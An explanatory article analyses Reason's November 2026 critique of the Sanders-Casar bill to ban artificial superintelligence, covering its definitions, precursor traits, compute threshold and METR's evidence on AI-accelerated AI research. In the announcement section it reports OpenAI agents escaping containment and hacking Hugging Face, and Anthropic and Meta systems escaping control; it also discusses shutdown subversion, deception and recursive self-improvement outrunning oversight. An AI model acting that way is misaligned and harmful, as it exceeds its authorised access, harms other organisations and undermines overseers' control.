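# Reason's Criticism of Bernie Sanders' Proposed Ban on Superintelligence

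## What did Reason say, and about which bill?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the US Congress that would permanently outlaw AI systems more capable than people at most intellectual work. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in September 2026. On 19 November 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason published Del Schlangen's criticism of the bill, headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do*. Schlangen claims that many of the people and companies that build, own, pay for or use today's AI would already be breaking the law on the day the bill took effect, although the bill's title names only a future technology.

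### Superintelligence and the terms around it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known in the field as frontier labs. Because the most capable models change, a law aimed at "the most advanced AI" covers different systems from year to year unless it sets a numerical threshold or names an ability.

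Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that equals human reasoning in every area, while superintelligence means AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described both as theoretical. Whether AI had reached AGI was already in dispute when Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reported that OpenAI released a model named Astra that day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Such disputes are hard to settle because a model can outdo specialists at one task and fail at another that most adults find easy. A criminal statute has to specify how many tasks count and whether the standard is an ordinary person or the best living expert.

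On the day of the announcement, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". This description combines two separate properties, since a system could be smarter than everyone and still obey people, or could escape its owners' control without being exceptionally intelligent. The sponsors fear the combination, and the bill's definition, discussed in the next section, has one part for ability and another for the power to destroy or disempower humanity.

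Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. In AI research and development (AI R&D), researchers choose a training method, write the code, run experiments on large clusters of chips and test the resulting models. If a model takes over part of that work and does it faster, its successor arrives sooner, and if the successor is also a better researcher, the next round is shorter still. People who fear RSI expect capabilities to grow faster than anyone can check them. According to *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were warning early this century that self-improving AI could rapidly exceed human oversight.

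AI's role in AI R&D can range from finishing a programmer's line of code to doing all of a laboratory's research by itself. All of these uses speed up R&D to some degree, but only complete automation is RSI in the full sense. Much of the argument about the bill is about where in that range a legal line would fall.

### From announcement to S. 5493

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September with a press release and a one-page summary, before releasing the full text. Walker called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. The proposal followed a run of incidents at AI companies. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped containment and hacked another firm, Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. According to the press release from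 Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The release also cited admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. Sanders concluded that it would be irresponsible to let the companies make their products more advanced, and Casar complained that the average food truck faces more regulation than cutting-edge AI.

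The one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. It also included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Most writers call a system that merely matches people AGI, so under this wording the ban would have covered AGI as well as superintelligence. The sponsors raised the threshold in the full text, released three weeks later. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, summarised the new test as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

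From the start, the sponsors meant to ban more than superintelligence itself. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders wrote on 3 September that the prohibition would also cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", and the September summary gave unauthorized cyberattacks as another example. Neither document included automating AI research among the abilities to be outlawed or removed, but the full text lists it first, and it is the ability Schlangen emphasizes most.

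Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill's full text on 23 September. Its three main parts are the permanent ban, a pause on developing "advanced" AI systems, and a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules that would end the pause. Stan reported that the bill counts a system as advanced if its training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call described the bill as "as-yet unnumbered" that afternoon, but it has since become S. 5493, a Senate bill in the 119th Congress.

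On a call with reporters that day, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring. He also drew attention to the ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. The examples Roll Call gave were helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sponsors were open about the precursor ban, but they presented the bill as leaving ordinary, useful AI alone, and Schlangen's article attacks that description.

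In the first reactions to the bill, several people who work at leading AI companies signed on in support. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes one of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' fear but doubts their bill. He wants an enforceable deal with China to end reckless competition, and he praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously, but he told Roll Call in a statement that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

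### The magazine and its outlook

Lanny Friedlander, a student at Boston University, founded Reason in 1968. The Reason Foundation, a nonprofit think tank in Los Angeles, now publishes it under the motto "free minds and free markets". American libertarians want a small state, broad personal liberty and markets with few restrictions, and they tend to distrust laws that create federal agencies and crimes, as S. 5493 would.

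The magazine had taken this line on AI well before November 2026, and against politicians of both parties. In October 2025 Reason (2025) criticised a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that would have made developers of advanced AI hand over code, training data and other details to the energy secretary on request, with a fine of $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. The bill also ordered officials to assess whether AI systems might reach superintelligence and to recommend measures in response, "including potential nationalization", which the magazine called ominous. In the August/September 2026 issue, the magazine's editor in chief turned to Sanders in *No One Can Control the Future*. Mangu-Ward (2026) declared in its title and subtitle that no one can control the future, "certainly not Bernie Sanders on AI".

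Reason's opposition to S. 5493 was therefore predictable. That is a reason to check Schlangen's quotations against the bill, but not to discount the argument, which draws on the bill's text and the sponsors' own statements. Someone with no libertarian sympathies could make the same case.

### The article of 19 November

Schlangen's article appeared in late November, two months after the September bill was unveiled, and was prompted by a narrower proposal. Early in November, Casar had posted "Ban RSI" on X. The day before, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. In an interview with the podcast *Machine Gods*, released on 11 November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against RSI, described it as a high priority for the next Congress, and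 thought some Republicans might back it. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen therefore treats the act's wording as the likely model for later legislation.

Schlangen first makes a general objection, that the bill seems to outlaw AI systems because of what they can do, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Even perfect definitions in the bill would not answer this objection. Answering it would require an argument that some abilities are too dangerous to leave legal until they cause harm. Schlangen also mocks the remedy, remarking that a plan to save humanity "naturally" requires a new Cabinet department.

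The bill also has drafting problems. It uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. The ban relies instead on precursor traits, which the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, whether for the public or only inside a company. The first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI R&D.

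Schlangen then compares this with the press release that accompanied the bill in September, where the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the bill's list. If today's models have these traits, and the bill bans any system that has one, then it bans the AI that frontier labs are developing now. Schlangen concedes that people could dispute whether the speed-up METR found is "great". But "automate" has no such qualifier, so on this reading any automation of AI research might be enough for a ban.

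The inference is valid, and it is awkward for the sponsors because they supplied the factual premise themselves. But it establishes less than the headline suggests. The press release is evidence of what two politicians believe about current models. It does not show that those models can automate AI research. A court would also have to decide from the statute whether a system automates a process when it does some of the steps or only when it does all of them. Schlangen's argument requires either the first reading or models that can already do all the steps.

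The sponsors might accept this conclusion. In the announcement of 3 September, Casar spoke of existing "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and said that Congress should immediately ban systems too powerful to control. Taken at face value, that is a call to ban some existing AI. If the sponsors want this, Schlangen has described the bill's purpose rather than a drafting error, and the dispute is again about the general charge. That reading is harder to reconcile with Casar's assurances later that month about what the bill would leave alone.

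Schlangen next objects to the criminal penalties, which cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which is a lower bar than knowingly or intentionally breaking the rule. Because the list of traits is broad, a developer who was unsure whether a new model could "greatly accelerate" research, and who went ahead anyway, might face prison for guessing wrong.

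## What would the bill prohibit?

S. 5493 has three restrictions, each with its own test and duration. A single model could fall under all three, and whether its developer has guessed wrong depends on which ones apply.

| Restriction | Test | Forbidden acts | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | The system outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Developing, deploying | Permanent |
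| Ban on precursor traits | The system displays at least one precursor trait | Developing, possessing, funding, deploying inside or outside a company | No reported end |
| Pause on advanced AI | Training took 10^25 or more operations | Developing | Until a new department has staff and rules |

### The definition of superintelligence

The bill would prohibit any AI system that meets either of its two criteria for superintelligence. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes these as exceeding human cognitive ability and having "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". An obedient system with a working off switch would be illegal if it did most intellectual work better than people. A system that was worse than people at most things would also be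 illegal if it could, for example, plan and release a pandemic that wiped out humanity.

Casar has described the ban differently. In remarks that appear in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described superintelligence as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". Loss of control is arguably implicit in the danger half, since people who still controlled a system could presumably switch it off before it disempowered them, but it is not part of the performance half. A developer who proved that a superhuman model stayed under control would therefore address Casar's worry but still break the law. S. 2938, Senator Hawley's AI bill, includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance in its definition of superintelligence, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills.

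The September test, matching or exceeding people across "a broad range" of tasks, was much stricter than the later one. Suppose human intellectual work consisted of 100 tasks, and a model equalled people at 60, beat them at 20 and did worse at 20. The September wording would ban the model because it matches or exceeds people at 80 tasks, which is surely a broad range. This half of the later test would not ban it, because the model would have to beat people at most tasks and it beats them at only 20.

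Intellectual work does not divide into equal tasks, so the meaning of "most" depends on what is counted. Programming could count as one domain or several hundred tasks. A model that excelled at little besides software and mathematics might therefore beat people at most tasks on one list but lose to them in most domains on another. The phrase "domains or tasks" would let a prosecutor choose which list to use.

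The danger half also changed. The summary by Sanders and Casar referred only to disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is a much lower bar than disempowering humanity, and a large enough disinformation campaign might meet it. Press accounts of the later text mention destruction and disempowerment, but not the government.

Raising the performance threshold addressed one early complaint. Gary Marcus (2026) opposed the proposal within hours of its announcement in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which reproduced a post on X highlighting the "match or exceed" wording. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, allowed that the country might need a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, but he thought a ban that was both permanent and unilateral went too far.

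The final text leaves the ban permanent. It partly addresses the description of the ban as "unilateral", because Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements against superintelligence. But the American ban would apply even before any such agreement was reached. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

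### The precursor traits

A definition of superintelligence that is too loose or too tight would matter less if the bill banned only superintelligence. The precursor ban applies much earlier, to systems that nobody would call superintelligent. Of the six traits on its list, Reason and Roll Call between them identify five:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development";
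- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

Neither account names the sixth. Resisting shutdown is a likely candidate because the September summary named it alongside cyberattacks, and hacking is on the list.

These accounts quote the bill at length only on the AI R&D trait. Qualifications in the full wording of the other traits could matter a good deal. "Deceive humans", for instance, might cover any false statement a model makes knowingly, or only a sustained effort to mislead the people supervising it. "Uplift" comes from research on weapons risk, where it means how much more a person can do with AI than with textbooks and a search engine. The amount of uplift depends on the person, since a model might help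 a beginner greatly and an expert hardly at all.

The bill would almost certainly ban systems that can change their own functions, since Reason and Roll Call both describe an outright ban. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls this ability "a warning sign to watch for", which suggests the far milder policy of monitoring.

The phrase that ties the traits together, "could lead to" superintelligence, is a harder problem. The six traits might be only examples, in which case a prosecutor could argue that longer memory, better planning or cheaper training also counts, since each could lead to superintelligence. Or the list might be complete, with the phrase only explaining why these six are on it. The bill's choice of verb could settle this, because American courts usually treat a definition that begins with "means" as complete and one that begins with "includes" as open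 to additions, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Burgess v. United States* (2008).

"Could lead to" might also limit the list by requiring prosecutors to show that a listed trait could lead to superintelligence in the particular system. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and a spam filter that retrains itself on the messages its users flag modifies its own functions, in a sense. The bill would cover both programs if having a listed trait were enough, but not if prosecutors also had to show that the trait could lead to superintelligence, because nobody has a plausible explanation of how it would in either program.

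The sponsors should adopt this limiting reading because it spares a lot of harmless software, but it would do little to help the frontier labs. Many people expect superintelligence to arrive through automated AI research, so a system with that trait would almost always meet the extra condition, especially since "could" sets no minimum probability. Schlangen's argument depends mainly on the AI R&D trait and holds under any of these readings if today's models have that trait.

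The precursor ban also covers more acts than the September summary led people to expect, since that document spoke only of developing and deploying.

The ban on possession would cover a company that keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its servers, even if nobody runs the model. It would also cover a hobbyist with a downloaded copy on a home computer. Someone who chats with a model over the internet has no copy and does not obviously possess or deploy anything.

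Funding clearly covers an investor who pays for a training run, but it is much less clear whether it covers a subscriber whose monthly fee helps pay for the next one. A court would probably not apply the term to ordinary customers, but a business that commissioned a custom model would face more legal risk.

Covering internal deployment makes sense given what the bill's sponsors fear. A lab could carry out recursive self-improvement using only models it never sells, while the public used older ones, and a law covering only products would not apply.

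The AI R&D trait is a "capacity", so the owner's purpose seems not to matter. A hospital that used a powerful coding model only to summarise patient records would still possess a system with this trait if the model could accelerate AI research. Reason and Roll Call both describe systems that "display" a trait. If the bill uses that verb, it might require observed behaviour, such as a safety test result. Developers would then have a reason to test less, because a trait that nobody had looked for would not have been displayed. The penalties for recklessness, which a later section examines, might partly offset that incentive.

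### What 10^25 operations means

The pause on advanced AI measures a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. For most language models, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (the fragments of words it learns from) are enough to estimate this.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations training requires per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

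Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. Three months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training compute was about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The bill would therefore class Llama 3.1 405B as "advanced," even though anyone could download it more than two years before the sponsors wrote the bill.

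Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number for a less restrictive purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings duties to test the model and report serious incidents. Llama 3.1 405B would fall below the threshold in S. 2938, which is 10^26 operations according to Congress Docket. That bill also lets the energy secretary propose a different definition for Congress to approve.

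Compute is easier to measure than intelligence, but a model trained with less compute can be more capable. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about half as many as Llama 3 70B, although DeepSeek-V3 was much more capable. As developers learn to do more with each operation, they can train increasingly capable models below a fixed compute threshold. The threshold also covers old models that have long since stopped being impressive.

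It is also hard to decide when a training run ends. Developers often continue training a finished model to improve its reasoning or adapt it for a customer. A model that took 9 × 10^24 operations would reach the 10^25 threshold after another 10^24, and a developer might claim that the additional training was a separate project. The sponsors seem to have anticipated something like this, since the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promised penalties in its release for attempts to "circumvent" the pauses as well as to violate them. If "development" includes every later adjustment, a company could not retrain a model already above 10^25 during the pause, even to fix a safety flaw.

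*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of operations used in AI training and separately restrict dangerous AI research. Inspectors would check the training limits by tracking AI chips. The agreement would preserve access to current, safe applications. S. 5493 also combines a compute limit with a restriction on dangerous progress, but it restricts models themselves, including their possession, rather than research.

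Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems is correct as a description of the pause. It contradicts a widely read post of 3 September, reproduced by Marcus, which announced that all American AI development would stop. Much of the medical AI that Casar praised is small. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of the threshold to train. But the assurance does not cover the precursor ban, for which neither Reason nor Roll Call reports any minimum size. A model too small for the pause could still have one of the six traits, and its owner could then neither develop it further nor keep it.

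### The department, and how the pause ends

Stan reports that the pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The September summary also required the department to have "model review processes" in place. None of these accounts gives a deadline.

New regulators take time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. A cabinet department would need a Senate-confirmed secretary, money from Congress, and rules that survive public comment and probably lawsuits. "Fully staffed" is also an odd condition, since every large agency has vacancies. Read literally, it would never be met, while a looser reading would leave the length of the pause largely to the president, who could shorten it by filling senior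 posts quickly and issuing brief rules, or prolong it by leaving posts vacant.

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A charter is a government's permission to operate in a given business under set conditions. National banks in the United States, for example, need one. The charter would apply to the whole company, so losing it over one model would threaten all of the company's work with advanced AI.

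Roll Call reports that the department's rules would require companies to submit plans for each model before development and to obtain final approval before public deployment. A board of outside experts would give scientific and technical advice. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would include the time between plan and approval, when a company might be using the model internally.

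A company can specify a model's size and training data in its plan, but it cannot reliably predict what the model will be able to do, because developers discover many abilities only by testing the finished system. A chartered company could therefore submit its plan, train its model as agreed, and then find that the model deceives people or speeds up AI research. None of these accounts describes a charter or an approved plan as an exception to the precursor ban. Without one, the company would be in violation as soon as it discovered such an ability, and arguably before.

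The precursor ban also limits what would change when the pause ends. Companies could then develop advanced systems that have none of the six traits. If the most capable models and their successors all have at least one of these traits, they would still be banned.

### Models that already exist

The pause would begin immediately, according to Stan. A company in the middle of a large training run would presumably have to stop before reaching 10^25 operations, since continuing would produce an advanced system. As reported, the pause restricts further development of models already above the threshold but does not require anyone to withdraw them, so a chatbot already on sale could stay on sale if the pause were the only restriction.

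None of the accounts gives a starting date for the two bans. A U.S. federal statute normally takes effect on the day the president signs it unless Congress specifies otherwise, so without a separate date the bans would also begin immediately.

The Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for what they did before a law existed, so nobody could go to prison for having trained a model in 2025. But possession is ongoing, and a company that still held the model's weights after the bill took effect would be committing a new offense. Schlangen's claim that the bill criminalizes AI already in use therefore depends mostly on the word "possess." Without it, the ban on development would apply only to future work, although a company that kept offering an existing model to customers would still be deploying it.

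Neither the sponsors' summary nor the press accounts mention an exemption for existing AI models. When Congress banned civilian possession of machine guns in 1986, it exempted guns that people already lawfully possessed. A similar exemption for AI models would be awkward for the sponsors, who cite the behaviour of existing models as a reason for the bill. It would also let labs keep systems that they might use to build successors.

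The September summary contains one hint of leniency. It directs the department to supervise both the "destruction" of superintelligence and the "removal" of dangerous capabilities. Removal would be unnecessary if every system with a dangerous capability had to be destroyed, so a developer could presumably keep a model that falls short of superintelligence once the dangerous capability was gone.

But the developer would still possess a model with the trait during the removal. Unless the bill grants a grace period or protects companies that cooperate with the department, a developer would have to admit to a crime to begin supervised removal. The department might choose not to refer such cases to prosecutors, but a later administration could reverse that policy.

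Removing a capacity is also technically difficult. Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse certain requests, which leaves the underlying ability in place. A model that declines to help with a cyberattack may still have the skill to carry one out, and people regularly find ways around such refusals. A law that bans a capacity would seem to require removing the skill itself. Developers can at least try to remove specialised knowledge of hacking or weapons design, though further training often brings it back. The capacity to accelerate AI research is harder to isolate because it consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and removing those skills would remove much of what customers pay for.

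## Does today's AI automate or greatly accelerate AI research?

A lab would have to attempt that removal only if its models had the trait in the first place. Schlangen's case that they do is short:

1. The bill bans any system with the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development".
2. Today's frontier models "can automate research to build smarter AI", as the sponsors themselves wrote.
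3. So the bill bans today's frontier models.

The conclusion follows only if "automate" means the same thing in both premises. A politician may say that AI automates research when it does a lot of researchers' work for them, while a criminal statute might require a system that runs the whole process.

### What the press release can prove

The sponsors' statements are politically embarrassing but would carry little weight in court. Judges start with the text that Congress enacted. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), the Supreme Court ranked floor statements by individual legislators among the least illuminating forms of legislative history, and a press release would presumably rank lower. To show what a particular model can do, prosecutors would need test results, internal records or expert witnesses, all of which the defence could challenge.

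The release might be slightly more useful as a clue to what "automate" means. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had not mentioned automated research on 3 September, and the trait and the sentence about automating research both appeared with the full text. The sponsors therefore seem to have added the trait believing that current models already had it. Since no lab's models were running its research alone in September, the sponsors presumably meant partial automation. A judge willing to look beyond the text could adopt that reading, although the other members of Congress who voted for the bill might have understood the word differently.

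### Any task, most tasks or the whole process

On the broadest reading, a system automates AI R&D if it can do any one part of the work without a person. Schlangen's remark in Reason that "automate" "needs no adverb" relies on this reading.

It would cover a great many systems. Software that searches for good training settings is older than ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, dates from 2021. Llama 3.1 405B can write a training script, grade another model's answers and produce examples for a new model to learn from, and Meta's licence expressly allows developers to use its output to improve other models. Much smaller models, including those that run on a laptop, can do the same things less well, so almost every general-purpose language model would be illegal.

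The bill's wording counts against this reading in two ways. First, a system must automate "the process" of AI R&D, which is an odd way to refer to one task within it. Second, courts try to interpret statutes so that no part is redundant. If automating any task were enough, the words "or greatly accelerate" would add almost nothing, because an AI system that greatly accelerates research does so by taking over some of the tasks.

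A middle reading, which requires a system to automate most of the work, is closer to how people ordinarily talk. People say a washing machine automates laundry even though someone has to load it and fold the clothes, and a car plant they call automated can employ thousands of people. But it is hard to decide what to count, and Anthropic's own figures support opposite conclusions.

Today's models easily qualify as automating or greatly accelerating AI research if the measure is the share of code they write. Walsh (2026) reported in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that AI had written 80% of Claude's codebase. The share is higher for new work. Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

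The volume of code is a poor measure of research, however. Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, which is over five times the second-quarter figure. The two documents may count code somewhat differently, but it is implausible that Anthropic's research sped up that much between spring and summer.

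In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its overall AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Here, "led" means that Claude directed the work under human supervision. Work in which a researcher decides what to try and Claude writes all the code doesn't count toward the 26%, which would explain how Claude could write nearly all the code but lead only about a quarter of the work. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may judge work like their own too generously or too harshly.

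On this measure, Claude did not automate most of Anthropic's R&D in August, but it might soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures. If the trend continues, Claude will lead most internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The projection relies on a few months of self-reported data and could easily be wrong by a year or more. But if the middle reading is right, Schlangen may be wrong only about the timing, since a bill that Congress passed in 2027 could ban frontier models soon after it took effect.

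On the strictest reading, a system must choose what to investigate, design and run the experiments, interpret the results, and train and test a better model, all without people. No current system is known to do this. A charge would fail if models cannot do just one of these steps, and METR seems to have found one they cannot do.

On 20 November, the day after Schlangen's article appeared, METR published new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, then checks which tasks a model can complete. On its original tasks, the length of task that frontier models could complete had been doubling every four months. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI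 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on some abilities, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is a routine part of AI R&D, because a lab can't deliberately improve a model without a way to tell whether the new version is better. The weakness probably comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the result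 was unsurprising and that much more work was needed. METR's update covers only public models, so the labs' unreleased ones may do better.

An earlier review of an older model supports the same conclusion. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D in any field, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating R&D in a key field. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI R&D well before fully automating it.

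The bill makes the same distinction with the word "or". The strictest reading of "automate" fits the sentence well because it gives each verb a separate meaning. "Automate" would cover a system that does all the research, perhaps no faster than people, and "greatly accelerate" would cover a system that speeds research up while people still do part of it. A court would probably choose this reading or the middle one, and neither clearly covers a model in use today. So Schlangen emphasizes the wrong verb. The article treats "automate" as decisive and "greatly accelerate" as debatable, but there is much better evidence that today's models greatly accelerate AI research than that they automate it.

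### What METR found at Anthropic

Most of that evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

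METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed how uncertain this estimate was and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is an overall judgement, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval.

The statistical estimate behind the judgement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR calculated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

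The interval covers only some of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how the analyst sets up the calculation. Different reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The most important alternative includes models from all developers and gives 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would give less reason to doubt 1.9.

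*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when progress first picked up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

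Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that the missing evidence includes METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report.

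A reader of the public report therefore has one benchmark index that suggests acceleration, an alternative calculation that suggests much less, and the word of evaluators who saw more than was published. That evidence would not be enough to convict anyone, but a prosecutor could subpoena the rest.

Schlangen's summary of METR's estimate is accurate but incomplete. It gives the right comparison period, restricts the finding to well-specified tasks and attributes a majority of the acceleration to AI, but it omits the range, the lower figure of 1.4 and the redactions. These omissions matter little where Schlangen is explaining why Casar posted "Ban RSI", but they matter more a few sentences later, when Schlangen asks whether "the doubling" would count as greatly accelerating research. There, Schlangen treats an uncertain estimate as settled fact and a measure of how fast models improve as a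 measure of how fast research goes.

### Is a doubling "great"?

The bill gives no number for "greatly", so a court would have to decide how much acceleration is enough and what has to be accelerated.

Suppose first that it is the pace at which models improve. METR's 80% is a share of the extra speed, so a doubling would mean that AI had raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI would have raised it to only 1.32. Most people would call an 80% increase great, but I doubt they would all say so of a 32% increase. Both figures also leave out whatever help AI was already giving between March 2024 and October 2025. A comparison with no AI would produce a larger number, and the bill does not obviously specify which comparison to make.

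But the bill refers to "the process" of research and development, which more naturally means the work than the results. Cotra explains in three steps why the work may have sped up far more than the models' improvement has.

A model's overall ability depends on how much compute goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that compute. Research improves the efficiency, and buying chips adds compute. Suppose research and chip purchases each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without buying chips any faster, researchers have to contribute three units instead of one. Under Cotra's own assumptions, the researchers' contribution has to increase about 2.5 to 3 times. She widens that range to 2 to 3 times because nobody knows exactly how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

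Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their labour does not double their discoveries. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

Rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

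Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Cotra thinks that after several months at the higher pace, the speed-up needed might be around 10 times, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

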